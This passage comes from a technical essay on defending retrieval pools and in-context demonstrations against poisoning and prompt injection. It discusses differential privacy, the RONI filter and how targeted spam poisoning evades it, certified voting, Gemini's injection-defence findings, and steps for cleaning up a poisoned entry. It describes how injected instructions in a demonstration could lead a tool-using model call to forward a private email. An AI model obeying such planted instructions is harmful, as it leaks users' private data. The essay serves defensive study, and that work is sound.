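The noise sometimes changes an answer that would have been right, and every answer reveals a little more about the demonstrations. In the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values are added, so 1,000 answers at 0.01 each total 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, adapt the method to retrieval by tracking the privacy loss of the examples the system selects and keeping the total within a set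 limit. They report substantially better results than earlier methods on classification and question answering.

These methods can protect people from outsiders who see the answers, but the service still holds the original records. *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2024) addresses cases where people don't trust whoever collects the data.

### What the poisoning defences miss

RONI does badly against attackers who know what the query will be. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends spam containing the rival's name and products, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In their tests, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's decision 60% of the time. RONI couldn't distinguish these attack emails from ordinary ones because they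 did little harm to the filter's accuracy on the validation emails.

The same attack would work on demonstrations, but the defender can also rerun the query after it arrives, leaving out one demonstration at a time. This shows whether the answer depends on a single demonstration, but not whether that demonstration is malicious, since nobody yet knows the correct answer. Certified voting doesn't rely on keeping the query secret. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the query and every detail of the defence, and limit only the number of malicious passages.

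Demonstrations that contain instructions cause a different problem. Voting limits their effect on the final answer, but not on any other actions the model takes. If each of the ten calls can send email, a call that reads a corrupted group can forward a private message before the service counts the votes. The separate calls should therefore run without access to tools, and only the combined answer should be able to trigger an action. RONI's tests should also run without tools, because testing a suspicious example means having the model read it.

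Google researchers tried using demonstrations to teach a model to ignore injected instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the demonstrations worked much better at the end of a conversation than at the start. Adding more didn't reliably help, and in one comparison the attacks succeeded more often with four positive and four negative examples than with one of each.

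None of these defences helps if the attacker writes the whole prompt. Voting would give the attacker all ten votes, and removing the bad examples would leave none. Defenders would then need other measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking its outputs or restricting its tools. By the four-part test, such an attack usually affects only the attacker's own conversation, so the main concern is what the attacker can get the model to do rather than harm to other users' answers.

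### Cleaning up after an attack

Deleting a bad entry is a quick repair, as the strict view emphasises, but it doesn't correct the answers already given. Suppose the service that answers 100,000 queries a day discovers a false example that has been in its retrieval pool for 30 days and appeared in 100 prompts a day. It could respond as follows:

1. Delete the entry.
2. Search the logs for the 3,000 prompts that contained it.
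3. Run those queries again without it and compare the answers.
4. Correct the answers that changed, and look for copies of the entry in agents' memories and other pools.

This depends on the service having recorded which examples went into each prompt. Without those records, any of 3 million answers could be wrong. If the service knows only that an answer was wrong, it first has to find the entry responsible. Attribution methods may help, and researchers have started to adapt them for this, as in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026).

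With poisoned training data, each of these steps is harder:

| | False example in a retrieval pool | False example in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Delete the entry | Retrain without the example, or go back to an earlier model |
| When the repair takes effect | With the next prompt | When the replacement model is in service |
| Finding the affected answers | Search the logs for prompts that contained the entry | Retest the model, since every answer comes from the altered weights |
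| What may remain | Copies of the entry and the results of past actions | Copies of the weights and the results of past actions |

A company that rents a model from its developer can't make the repairs in the last column. It has to switch models or wait for the developer to release a new one.

If a service trains on its own answers, an answer influenced by a false example can change the next model's weights, and deleting the example from the pool will not undo that change. The service would have a better chance of preventing this if it waited before training on new answers and recorded which demonstrations were used to produce each one.
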